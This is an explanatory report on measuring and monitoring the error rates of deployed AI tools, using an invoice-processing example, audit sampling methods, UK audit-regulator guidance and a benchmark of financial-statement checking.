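For the assisted pilot, the criterion should compare clerks who have the tool with clerks who don't. If the tool saves a lot of time, she might accept a slightly higher error rate, but she has to say how much higher. Statisticians call this limit a non-inferiority margin. The Kenyan trial didn't set one. Its results were consistent with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more, so it would have met a margin of 2 more if the researchers had declared that in advance. A margin chosen after the results are in is much less convincing, because anyone can pick one that the tool meets.

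*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends starting with hidden outputs, then moving to a limited rollout with stopping criteria fixed in advance. The director might stop the pilot if the company pays any fake invoice over £10,000 that the tool approved, or if the backlog of held invoices exceeds three days' work. She also needs a fixed date for the main decision. If she checks the results every Friday and accepts the tool the first time it passes, a bad tool is more likely to pass by chance than if she checks once.

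Finally, the criteria should cover changes to the tool during the pilot. If the vendor updates it after the accountants have checked 600 of 1,000 invoices, only the last 400 test the version she would be buying. With 16 errors in those 400, the error rate is still 4%, but the interval widens from 3.0%–5.4% to 2.5%–6.4%. She can refuse updates during the pilot or restart the count after each one.

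The same goes for mistakes in the pilot itself. In Nigeria, a software fault always showed physicians the original plan before the revised one for almost four weeks. They tended to judge whichever plan they read first more harshly, so those ratings would have favoured the AI. When Abaluck and colleagues discovered the fault, they publicly recorded their plan for handling it, and they used only the physicians' ratings from the 491 visits after the correction.

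## Measuring errors after launch

In the first full month after the director launches the tool, staff report 200 errors on 40,000 invoices, or 0.5%. That rate counts only the errors that somebody noticed and reported, so it doesn't show that the tool does four times better in live use than on the benchmark, where its error rate was 2% according to the vendor's brochure.

### Why reports and corrections miss errors

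Suppliers complain when the tool wrongly holds their invoices, because they don't get paid, but a fraudster has no reason to report that a fake invoice was approved. Complaints therefore reveal wrong holds much better than missed fraud, which usually costs more.

Clerks' corrections have the same gap. Clerks open the invoices that the tool holds and release the good ones, but they have no reason to open the ones it approves. A count of releases would include most wrong holds but none of the bad invoices that the tool approved. It would also include some bad invoices that hurried clerks released by mistake. Checking only the tool's low-confidence cases would also miss errors, since it makes some with high confidence.

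Pinterest has compared user reports with random samples. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company samples its content every day to estimate the share of views that went to posts that break its rules. Many users never report such posts, some seek them out, and rare violations produce too few reports to track. The estimated share correlated only weakly with confirmed reports. Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how much user reports undercount violations.

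Asking users for more feedback may not help much. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, quote a practitioner who expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Some errors are also hard to see. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that draft clinical notes, warns that omissions may be especially hard for people to spot, as they are for AI judges. Still, it reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% in notes made by speech recognition.

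*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classifies 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as "silent", meaning that people discovered them only weeks or months later, through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. One researcher chose this small set, and it cannot include failures that nobody discovered.

Reports are still useful for finding out what goes wrong. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) looked at real conversations in which a model had failed to fix its answer without feedback. In these conversations, an AI judge preferred the answer that solved the user's problem only 34% to 54% of the time. The director should read all 200 reports, but she needs another way to count the errors.

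### Drawing a random audit sample

A random audit sample is a set of live outputs that the company picks by chance, with known probabilities, and checks in full. Before drawing one, the director needs a log of every output. For each invoice, the log should record the document as it arrived, the tool's decision and confidence, the threshold, and the tool's version. Without the log, she can't list the cases to draw from or tell which version made a mistake.

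She then has a computer choose the sample. The simplest method gives every invoice a random number and takes the 400 lowest. Pinterest uses a variation that favours posts with many views or a high risk score. It gives each post a weight *w* and a random number *U* between 0 and 1, calculates −log(*U*)/*w*, and keeps the posts with the lowest results. When the sample is a small share of the total, doubling a post's weight roughly doubles its chance of selection. New posts without a risk score get a typical one so they can still enter the sample. Every kind of invoice also needs some chance of selection, because weighting cannot make up for a kind that has none.

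The accountants who check the sample shouldn't see the tool's confidence. An accountant who knows that the tool reported 99% confidence will probably look less carefully for mistakes. Ideally, the accountants also decide each case before seeing the tool's decision.

They should record the true answer as well as whether the tool was right, so that the director can test a later version against it. They can't take that answer from the company's payment records, which may repeat the tool's mistake. Bajaj cites Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software. The Post Office treated its figures as the truth, which led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 sub-postmasters. Bajaj lists Horizon among AI failures, although it was ordinary software, but checking an AI system against records based on its own output can be just as circular.

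### Weighting the results

Suppose the tool assigned low confidence to 8,000 of the month's invoices and high confidence to the other 32,000. The accountants check 200 from each group.

| Tool's confidence | Invoices | Checked | Errors found | Error rate | Estimated errors in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8,000 | 200 | 40 | 20% | 1,600 |
| High | 32,000 | 200 | 4 | 2% | 640 |
| Both | 40,000 | 400 | 44 | 5.6% | 2,240 |

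Each low-confidence invoice in the sample stands for 40 invoices, and each high-confidence one stands for 160. The live error rate is therefore 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%. Dividing 44 errors by 400 checks would give 11%, almost twice as high, because half the sample came from the low-confidence invoices, which make up only a fifth of the total.

The margin of error uses the same shares, squared:

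- margin = 1.96 × √(sum over groups of share² × error rate × (1 − error rate) / number checked)

This gives a margin of 1.9 percentage points, so the live error rate is roughly between 3.7% and 7.5%. Because the high-confidence group had only 4 errors, a range built from Wilson intervals is safer. That range is 4.2% to 8.3%.

If all 200 staff reports were genuine, staff reported about one error in eleven. Only about 400 bad invoices arrive each month, so at least 1,840 of the 2,240 errors must have been wrong holds. Clerks probably released most of those without reporting them.

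Even if the tool is badly overconfident, the weighted error rate isn't biased, because the method uses confidence only to sort outputs into groups and takes each group's error rate from human checks. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on questions with images and found all of them overconfident on average, by up to 59.6 percentage points.

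How to divide the checks between the groups depends on their sizes and error rates. The best number for each group is proportional to:

- share of all cases × √(error rate × (1 − error rate))

For the invoices, that means checking 167 with low confidence and 233 with high confidence. The director can't know the error rates beforehand, but last month's are good enough. Checking 200 of each would be almost as good. Matching the live mix, with 80 low and 320 high, would widen the margin to 2.1 points, and ignoring confidence would widen it to 2.3.

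Choi and colleagues got the opposite result for equal groups. They simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions, with 200 human labels per audit. The typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when each confidence band got the same number of labels, and 2.46 when the labels matched the live mix. Most answers fell into a few bands, so equal allocation put many labels in bands that hardly affected overall accuracy. If one group contains nearly all the cases, it should get most of the checks.

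Better-chosen groups can save much more work than in the invoice example. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) grouped images by how likely a model was to classify them correctly. On some datasets, this was ten times as efficient as simple random sampling.

### Prediction-powered inference

An AI judge could check all 40,000 invoices, but its mistakes would bias the result. Pinterest uses a language model to label its daily sample, and monitors the model's mistakes but doesn't normally correct the published estimate for them. These mistakes can greatly distort the estimate when violations are rare. If 0.1% of views went to violating posts and the model wrongly flagged 1% of the other views, the estimate would be about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

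Prediction-powered inference uses a small human sample to remove this bias. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the formula for a yes-or-no outcome, which for an error rate is:

- estimated error rate = judge's rate on unchecked outputs − (judge's rate on checked outputs − human rate on checked outputs)

Suppose next month the accountants check a simple random sample of 400 invoices and find 22 errors, or 5.5%. The judge flags 28 of the same 400, or 7%, which is 1.5 percentage points too high. It flags 8% of the remaining 39,600, so subtracting 1.5 points gives an estimated error rate of 6.5%.

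The director's earlier estimate of 4% came from the tuned version of this method, which adds only a fraction, λ, of the difference between the judge's two rates:

- estimated error rate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on unchecked outputs − judge's rate on checked outputs)

The best λ is roughly the covariance of the human and AI verdicts divided by the variance of the AI verdicts. It is about 0.6 for an AI judge that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 3% of correct outputs, so the estimated error rate is 5.5% + 0.6 × 1% = 6.1%. If the true error rate is 5.6%, the margin of error is 2.3 percentage points with the accountants' checks alone, 2.0 with the basic formula and 1.7 with the tuned one. Without the AI judge, a margin of 1.7 points would take about 740 human checks instead of 400.

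With a poor judge, the basic formula can give a less precise estimate than ignoring the judge. If this judge wrongly flagged 10% of correct outputs, the variance would nearly double. The tuned version would reduce λ to about 0.3 and still be slightly more precise than ignoring the judge.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) lists the assumptions behind the method. The checked and unchecked outputs must come from the same population, which random selection ensures. If the accountants checked only invoices that staff had complained about, the judge's bias on those would be weak evidence of its bias on the rest. The judge must also be independent of the checked cases, so the director can't use the same 400 invoices both to improve the judge's instructions and to correct for its bias. Finally, the judge must have everything it needs to score every output.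 If the director samples low- and high-confidence invoices at different rates, she has to apply the formula within each group and then weight the results.

In practice, the savings in human labeling can be useful but modest. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) describes how Amazon used a version of the method to evaluate search rankings. On a public benchmark, adding an AI judge to 30 human labels reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human labels would have achieved. In a live system, 100 human labels and two hours of expert work were enough to pick the best of three variants, and a later test on customers confirmed the choice.

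Choi and colleagues used a different method from prediction-powered inference, and their results seem much bleaker. They used human labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, then corrected its count with Rogan and Gladen's formula. The judge would have saved human labels in only 6 of 56 pairings of a model and a judge on text questions, and in none on questions with images. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has lower variance than this correction in large samples. Choi and colleagues' results also show that a judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it will save labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, yet using it would have required four times as many human labels as a plain random audit.

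### Late and missing answers

Sometimes even the accountants can't tell whether the tool was right. They may discover a duplicate only when the supplier sends a statement two months later, and they may never discover a good fake. In medical AI, too, the true outcomes are often delayed, costly or unavailable, as Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*.

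If the correct answers arrive late, recent months look better than they should. The director should compare months at the same age, for example by counting the errors known 60 days after each month ends. She can still publish an early figure if she marks it as provisional and revises it later.

She can calculate a best and worst case when some answers never arrive. For example, she may be unable to check 10 of the 200 high-confidence invoices because the suppliers don't answer the phone. The overall error rate is still 5.6% if the tool was right about all 10. If it was wrong about all 10, the high-confidence error rate is 7% and the overall rate is 9.6%. Leaving them out assumes that they resemble the other invoices, which is doubtful if fake suppliers are the ones who don't answer.

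### Drift charts and repeated looks

An error rate can change even if nobody changes the tool. Dolin and colleagues distinguish three causes. The inputs may change, for example when more builders start sending photographs. The mix of outcomes may change, as when fraud rises before Christmas. Or the right answer for the same input may change, for example because of a new tax rule.

The company can track the share of all invoices that are photographs, are held or get low-confidence decisions, without any human checks. A sudden jump in one of these shares is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure errors. More photographs may do no harm if they are clear, and a new tax rule could cause hundreds of errors without changing what the invoices look like.

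The accountants can track errors directly by checking a random 100 invoices every week. Suppose they normally find 5 errors. A basic control chart raises an alarm when a week's count is more than three standard deviations above normal, which here means 12 errors or more. False alarms would occur about once every four years. If the error rate doubled to 10%, the chart would take a little over three weeks on average to raise the alarm, but a smaller rise could take months.

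A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart is better at finding small, lasting rises, because it adds up the excess from week to week:

- new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this week's errors − allowance)

With an allowance of 6.5 errors, weekly counts of 8, 9, 7, 10 and 9 give running totals of 1.5, 4, 4.5, 8 and 10.5. If the director has set the alarm at 10, it goes off in the fifth week, although no week reached 12 errors. She should also chart handwritten and foreign invoices separately, since an average can hide a problem in a small group.

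Dolin and colleagues recommend testing whether performance has fallen by more than a margin chosen in advance, because with enough data almost any difference becomes statistically significant, including ones too small to matter. They cite a review that found post-launch monitoring plans for only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Their proposals cover systems that predict or diagnose, but not language models.

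Repeated looks at the data are as risky after launch as during the pilot. If the director runs an ordinary test every week with a 5% chance of a false alarm, she has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²). An anytime-valid test avoids this problem however often she looks. She can build one by imagining a bet against the claim that the error rate is at most 5%. The stake starts at £1. Each error doubles it, and each correct decision multiplies it by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. If the claim is true, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, so she can reject the claim as soon as it does. If the true rate is 10%, the stake takes about 150 invoices on average to reach £20.

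*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to auditors who choose each new case based on what they have already found. In one experiment, the method detected failures in a language model system that extracts patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. Choosing cases this way is good for finding weaknesses, but it doesn't give a live error rate, because an auditor searching for failures will find far more of them than a random sample would contain.

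### Restarting after an update

The 5.6% error rate applies only to the version that processed that month's invoices. If the vendor installs a new version on 15 April and the error rate goes from 4% to 8%, April's average of about 6% is not the error rate of either version. As in the pilot, the director should restart the count on the day of the update. She should also start a new chart.

She may not know about an update. Many vendors build on another company's language model, and Bajaj lists unannounced changes by that company as a type of drift. As a simple defence, she can rerun the same 200 old invoices every morning and check whether any decisions have changed. If the tool's answers normally vary between runs, she has to check whether more decisions have changed than usual.

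She can run a quick first test of the new version on the audited invoices, because the accountants recorded the true answers. Suppose it makes 30 errors on the 200 invoices from the old low-confidence group and 10 on the 200 from the old high-confidence group. Its weighted error rate is 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 5% = 7%, up from 5.6%, even though the total number of errors fell from 44 to 40. The new version is better on the low-confidence invoices but worse on the high-confidence ones, which are far more common. She would still need a fresh random sample, since the old invoices can't reflect later changes in the mix, and the vendor may have tuned the new version on them.

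An update to the AI judge also requires new checks. Pinterest tests its labelling model on expert-labelled cases before using it, sends a random subset of each day's sample to human reviewers, and records which model and instructions produced each label. When it changes the risk scores used for sampling, it runs the old and new scores side by side. The two estimates should agree within their margins of error, because the weighting corrects for the scores' effect on sampling.

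### What practitioners cannot yet do

NIST AI 800-4 (Rao and colleagues, March 2026) is a report that draws on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Practitioners said they lacked agreed standards for what to monitor and how. They also lacked reliable correct answers to compare live outputs with, and some didn't know what baseline to use or how large a change should trigger action.

Other problems come from how companies build AI systems. One request may pass through several firms' software, each with its own log, so nobody has a full record. Privacy rules may also prevent the firms from sharing their logs. Vendors release new features faster than their customers can check them, and human review is expensive and hard to expand as quickly as usage grows.

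NIST lists how often to monitor and how to balance automated and human checks as open questions. The invoice example partly answers them. The director can choose a frequency based on how long she is willing to leave a doubled error rate undetected, and she can use the formula for λ to decide how much weight to give the judge. But she has a fairly clear definition of an error and her own log, while a company whose chatbot gives open-ended advice to millions of people may have neither.

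Rao and colleagues collected opinions and published examples, so their report can't show how many organisations face each problem. Their literature review also stopped in June 2025, so it leaves out later work such as Pinterest's 2026 paper on daily sampling.

### Review share

Once a company knows its tool makes errors, it has to decide how many outputs people should check. The review share is the proportion they must check to keep the remaining errors under a stated limit. Clerks already look at held invoices, so this decision matters most for outputs that nobody would otherwise see. Suppose the tool also assigns each invoice to a department's budget, and the director will accept wrong budgets on at most 1% of invoices.

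She has the accountants check a random 1,000 assignments, then sorts them by the tool's stated confidence:

| Stated confidence | Invoices | Errors | Errors left if clerks check this group and all those above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| 60% to 80% | 150 | 12 | 13 |
| 80% to 90% | 150 | 6 | 7 |
| Above 90% | 600 | 7 | 0 |

If clerks checked everything with a confidence below 90%, they would review 40% of cases and leave 7 errors in 1,000, or 0.7%. Because she chose that threshold after seeing the errors, she tests it unchanged on a second random sample of 1,000. If 9 errors in that sample have a confidence of 90% or higher, the remaining error rate is 0.9% and the threshold passes, though not conclusively, because the 95% interval runs from 0.5% to 1.7%.

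The calculation also assumes that clerks correct every error in the assignments they check. If they corrected only 60% of the 43 errors below the threshold in the first sample, about 24 errors per 1,000 would remain, more than twice the limit. She also has to keep auditing a random sample of the assignments that clerks skip, since the tool's confidence may become less reliable over time.

In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured review shares for six kinds of document work in financial services, such as extracting the terms of a fund and reconciling accounts. He ran four language models in three set-ups on each kind of work, for a total of 72 configurations, and repeated every run three times. A configuration passed his demonstration bar if it got everything right on one case in one run. His production bar required at least 99% accuracy, identical results on repeated runs, citations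 that appeared in the source, and stated confidence that helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

Fifty-seven of the 72 configurations passed the demonstration bar, but only 32 passed the production bar. Of the 25 that passed only the demonstration bar, 22 failed on accuracy and 15 on confidence. Three failed only because their answers changed between runs, which a single demonstration can't show.

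To calculate the review share, Ahuja used half the cases to set a confidence threshold and the other half to test it, with a limit of 1% on remaining errors.

| Set-up | Review share | Configurations that kept within the limit | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Cites sources and states its confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Also checks its own answers | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

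Asking for citations and confidence cut the review share by about half, but exceeded the error limit in three configurations. Having the model also check its own answers nearly doubled the response time again and reduced review only slightly more. This self-checking set-up exceeded the error limit in only one more configuration than asking for citations and confidence did, although Ahuja singles it out for doing so.

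The 100% review figure for the plain set-up is partly a matter of definition. Ahuja reasons that without stated confidence, a reviewer has no basis for skipping any output, but a reviewer could check a random selection. The plain set-up had an overall error rate of 3.8%, so correcting a random three-quarters of its outputs would have brought the rate below 1%. It made no errors in extracting fixed fields, so that task met the limit without review.

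The tests of the limit were also small. The study scored 5,093 outputs, or about 71 per configuration including repeats, so the half used for testing averaged about 35 outputs per configuration. One missed error in 35 is 2.9%, and even a perfect result is consistent with a true error rate of several per cent.

Ahuja worked alone and set both bars from his own view of what a regulated firm needs, and he publishes them so that others can dispute them. Four of the six tasks used synthetic documents, which are cleaner than real ones. He also found one wrong entry in the answer key, which had penalised two models for correct answers. On one of the two tasks with real documents, summarising fund filings, the stated confidence was almost useless because a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one only about 52% of the time. A firm with messier documents could easily need a review share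 well above 49%, and it can find out only by repeating the two-sample test on its own work.

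## Error rates when AI is used in financial audits

Every year, the company's external auditors must decide how far to rely on its records. They can't examine all 480,000 invoices by hand, so they check a small random sample and use it to estimate an upper limit on the error rate in the rest. The finance director can use the same method to test a supplier's stated error rate.

### Attribute sampling

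Suppose clerks must match every invoice to a purchase order before paying it. A payment that breaks this rule is a deviation. In attribute sampling, auditors pick payments at random, record whether each is a deviation, and draw a conclusion about the deviation rate among all payments. Before sampling, they choose a tolerable deviation rate, the highest rate at which they would still rely on the rule.

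Sampling risk is the risk that the auditors reach a different conclusion from a sample than they would from examining every payment. The more dangerous mistake is to rely on a rule that people often break. At 95% confidence, the auditors accept at most a 5% chance of relying on the rule when the true rate of violations is at the tolerable limit.

If 5% of payments were deviations, a random sample of 59 would contain none only 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). Finding no deviations in 59 payments therefore supports a rate below 5%. A sample of 58 is just too small, because the chance would be 5.1%. With a tolerable rate *T* and *k* deviations in the sample, the auditors need the smallest *n* for which:

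- sum over *i* from 0 to *k* of C(*n*, *i*) × *T*ⁱ × (1 − *T*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 5%

| Deviations found | Sample needed to support a rate below 5% | Below 2% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 149 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 236 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 313 | 628 |

The top row nearly matches the rule of three. The size of the population hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so a sample of 59 supports the same conclusion for 480,000 invoices as for 40,000.

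The auditors have to choose a row before they start. Suppose they plan to check 59 payments but find one deviation, so they check another 34 to reach the 93 in the second row. If they accept the control when those 34 are clean, their total risk of accepting a control with a 5% deviation rate is 7.5%, because the control had two chances to pass.

Attribute sampling counts deviations without weighting them by value, so a deviation in a £20 stationery order counts the same as a £200,000 fake invoice. It also assumes that auditors recognise a deviation when they see one. Failing to do so is an example of non-sampling risk, the chance of reaching a wrong conclusion for reasons other than the choice of sample. A larger sample does not remove this risk.

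### Testing a supplier's stated error rate

To test the invoice tool, the director counts its wrong decisions instead of deviations. Her supplier claims an error rate of 2%. According to the table, she could confirm that the rate is below 2% by checking 149 random live invoices and finding no errors. But a tool with a true error rate of 1%, half what the supplier claims, would pass that test only 22% of the time, so she would probably reject it.

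It is more useful to choose two rates: one at which the tool should usually pass and one at which it should almost always fail. If she would be happy with 2% but could not accept 5%, she can choose from these plans:

| Invoices checked | Most errors allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1% | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 30% | 5% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% | 44% | 5% |
| 181 | 4 | 96% | 70% | 5% |
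| 311 | 9 | over 99% | 90% | 5% |

As in her pilot, a larger sample mainly helps good tools to pass. (The pilot's rule was slightly stricter, giving a tool at the limit a 2% chance of passing instead of 5%.)

A failed test doesn't prove that the supplier's claim of a 2% error rate is false. A tool with that rate makes more than one error on average in 59 invoices, so a single error fails the first plan but is no evidence against the claim. Four or more errors would be evidence against it, because a tool with a 2% error rate would make that many only about 3% of the time. With one to three errors, she can't confirm that the rate is below 5% or rule out 2%.

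These plans, like the pilot's rule, assume that errors are independent. Misses need a separate test. To support a miss rate below 5%, she needs 59 invoices that she knows are bad, and the AI must approve none of them.

### When AI reads every item

An AI tool could read all 480,000 invoices, which would eliminate sampling risk, but it could still be wrong about any of them. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, says in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (March 2026) that AI can produce results for entire populations, but the result for each item may be less conclusive than in traditional audit work. Auditors may be unable to compare the two kinds of evidence numerically, so they have to use judgement.

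Checking every invoice with an AI tool is sometimes clearly better than sampling. Suppose 50 of the 480,000 invoices are fake. A random sample of 299 has only a 3% chance of including any of them, while a tool that recognised just 30% of fakes would find about 15. If the tool also wrongly flagged 1% of good invoices, the auditors would have to pick out those 15 from about 4,800 false alarms, but the sample would probably contain no fakes at all. The FRC accepts this kind of reasoning and allows a higher risk of wrong outputs if the procedure as a whole reduces the risk of a wrong audit opinion by more than the alternatives would.

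But a tool's misses may not be random. If it can't recognise a forged purchase order, it will pass every forgery, whether it reads 59 invoices or 480,000. An auditor who phones the suppliers about 299 randomly chosen invoices and finds no forgeries has better evidence about forgery than one who relies on the tool to read all 480,000.

The auditors can examine every invoice the tool flags and a random sample of 299 that it passes. If they find no deviations in the sample, the deviation rate among the passed invoices is probably below 1%. That could still leave several thousand invoices with deviations, so the claim "we tested 100% of transactions" provides much less assurance than it seems to.

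### Three risks in the regulator's guidance

The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes the guidance as the first of its kind from any audit regulator. The guidance covers generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out several steps towards a goal with some autonomy. The FRC divides the risks to audit quality into three categories.

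The first risk is that the output is deficient. The model may invent, omit or distort information, reason badly or contradict itself. The auditor's instructions can also be at fault. In one of the guidance's examples, an auditor asks a tool to assess a company's controls one by one and then combine the results. The auditor doesn't ask it to look for weaknesses that the controls share, so it may rate the controls too highly overall.

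The second risk is that an auditor misuses a good output. For example, a tool might correctly find and summarise the leases in a set of contracts. If the auditor mistakes this for a summary of the full contracts, they may overlook an obligation that should appear in the accounts.

The third risk is that the audit firm's methodology doesn't meet auditing standards, even if the tool works and the staff follow instructions. For example, a firm might overestimate the strength of the evidence it gets from having AI read every invoice, and cut other checks too far. A tool's error rate measures only the first of these risks, so an audit could still go wrong in the other two ways even if the rate were zero.

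### Certifying a tool for one use

Audit firms often certify a tool before their teams may use it. The FRC assumes that they certify it for a particular use, so good results on board minutes would not qualify the same tool to review contracts. The FRC suggests testing the tool on a diverse range of cases, including ordinary ones, unusual ones, and ones that target known weaknesses. Such a test probably has a higher share of difficult cases than a normal audit, so the firm would have to reweight the results to estimate the live error rate.

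The guidance sets no maximum error rate. It leaves the number and seriousness of acceptable errors to professional judgement, partly because much of the testing is qualitative. This is reasonable for a summary, which can be wrong in many ways, but two firms could therefore certify tools with very different error rates for the same job.

How much testing a firm needs depends on how closely people will review the output. In one of the guidance's two worked examples, a tool summarises board minutes. Because the auditor still has to read the minutes, the firm can certify a tool that makes more mistakes than it would otherwise accept. For example, a firm that wants at most 1% of outputs to remain wrong could use a tool that gets 1% wrong with no review, or one that gets 4% wrong with reviewers who catch three-quarters of the errors. The second option requires evidence about the reviewers as well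 as the tool, and the guidance warns that people tend to trust automated output too much.

### The contract-review example

The other worked example involves less human review. Auditors checking a company's revenue often read a sample of its contracts, and the audit firm wants AI to pick the risky ones. A language model extracts terms that may indicate risk, such as refunds or contingent payments, and evaluates those that need interpretation. Ordinary software then turns the results into a risk score for each contract. The auditors test every contract that scores above a threshold and can see which terms raised its score.

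Because nobody checks the tool's classification of each contract, the FRC concludes that its performance in testing is "a good proxy" for its performance in use. This is true only if the test contracts resemble the client's. The FRC's example requires a diverse and representative test set and limits the tool to suitable audits, but a set that is representative for the whole firm may contain few contracts like a particular client's.

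Suppose a client has recorded revenue wrongly on 50 of its 1,000 contracts. An AI tool selects 100 contracts it rates as high risk, including 40 of the 50. The auditors find errors in 40% of the contracts they test, although the rate across all 1,000 is 5%. They can't use the tables for attribute sampling, because those tables assume a random sample.

The other 10 errors are among the 900 contracts the tool did not select. The guidance tells auditors to stay alert for signs that those contracts are riskier than expected, but they would be looking for these signs in the 100 selected contracts. A random sample of 59 unselected contracts would be a more direct check and would have about an even chance of including at least one of the 10 errors. The example doesn't include such a sample, though it allows for other procedures on the same revenue.

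Lowering the threshold would catch more of the 50 but give the auditors more contracts to read. The firm sets the threshold by comparing the tool with the firm's existing ways of choosing risky contracts and allowing for the tool's mistakes in testing.

### What audit firms monitor

A firm could check these judgements by tracking how its tools perform on real audits. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the six largest UK audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) certify automated tools. None formally monitored the tools to quantify their effect on audit quality. The firms mostly counted how many teams used a tool, typically for licensing.

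All six firms tested whether tools worked as intended before releasing them, but only two recorded a tool's limitations in the certification documents. The other four relied on training and guidance to explain them. Firms typically recertified a tool only after a change, and usually depended on the person responsible for the tool to notice that it needed recertification. One firm also required recertification at least every three years. That may be often enough for a program that adds up journal entries, but a language model could go through many versions in that time.

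The finding covers automated tools in general, including ordinary data analysis, and the evidence dates from 2024. At that time, the firms used generative AI only for things like chatbots and planned to add AI-specific checks to their certification. They may have improved their monitoring since.

The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026), published in July, reports that some firms now use generative AI to carry out audit procedures and write documentation. Inspectors saw limited use of generative AI on the audits they examined, but AI that scores transactions for risk or matches them to evidence was increasingly common. The FRC promised a further review of how the largest firms govern, control and monitor generative AI. Its list of published reviews, *Audit Thematic Reviews*, did not include one as of September 2026.

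Neither the 2025 review nor the 2026 report gives a measured error rate from live audits. For now, outsiders have to rely mainly on benchmarks.

### Clean and altered financial statements

*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested whether language models could tell if a company's financial statements were numerically consistent. The main comparison used 43 clean sets of statements from large American companies and 62 altered ones. Each altered set had one number changed by up to about 20%, so that, for example, net income no longer matched between two statements. The models received a checklist of relationships to verify. The table shows some results from the 14 complete model runs, along with those of a simple program that checked 15 fixed rules.

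| System | Altered statements caught | Clean statements wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Fixed rules | 51.6% | 0% | 71.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% | 61.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and five others | 100% | 100% | 59.0% |

Nine of the 14 runs raised false alarms on 95% to 100% of the clean statements. The seven models in the bottom row answered "error" every time, which gave them 59% accuracy because 62 of the 105 sets contained an error. Llama 4 Maverick had the same accuracy but a very different pattern of mistakes. On the full benchmark, where 97.8% of the 1,985 sets contain an error, a model that always answered "error" would score 97.8%.

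Panda examined GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms and found that 39 pointed to real differences between the numbers shown. In those cases the arithmetic was correct, but the statements were abbreviated, so the visible items often didn't add up to the totals. For Cisco, GPT-4.1 added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then reported an error because total current assets were $35.0 billion. The difference came from assets that the abbreviated statement left out.

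The checklist probably increased false alarms by telling models to compare items with totals. Panda wrote another version that warned models about missing items, but did not test it across the models. MiniMax M2.5 flagged everything under three different prompts, so the prompt wording can't explain all the false alarms. Still, auditors shouldn't expect a false-alarm rate of 95% to 100% on complete statements.

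The fixed rules had a similar problem. With 15 rules that always held in the clean data, the program raised no false alarms but missed about half the errors. When Panda added rules that ignored missing items, for a total of 30, the program caught every error but also wrongly flagged every clean statement. An audit firm could use ordinary software to check relationships that must hold exactly, and use the language model only for those that require judgement.

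### No false alarms in 43 cases

Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms on the benchmark's 43 clean statements, but showing with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 5% would require 59 clean statements without an error. A model with a 6.7% false-alarm rate would still have a 5% chance of getting all 43 right. Panda's Wilson interval gives a slightly higher upper limit of 8.2%. Since most published statements add up correctly, a false-alarm rate near 7% could easily produce more false alarms than correct detections.

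Claude Sonnet 4's perfect result on the altered statements was partly due to how Panda had altered them. Raising $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, and the decimals look odd in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered numbers to match the rest, the share of errors the model caught fell from 100% to 79% (49 of 62), though it still raised no false alarms. Qwen 3 235B's share fell from 93.5% to 83.9%, while Llama 4 Maverick's did not change. The other models had no complete rounded test, so ranking them on the original results would be unwise.

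Claude Sonnet 4 flagged none of the clean statements, but the later models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged all of them. An audit firm that certified the older model and then upgraded without retesting would have replaced a useful checker with one that flagged everything. The strongest models of late 2026 may do much better, but this result is a good reason to test them before assuming that.

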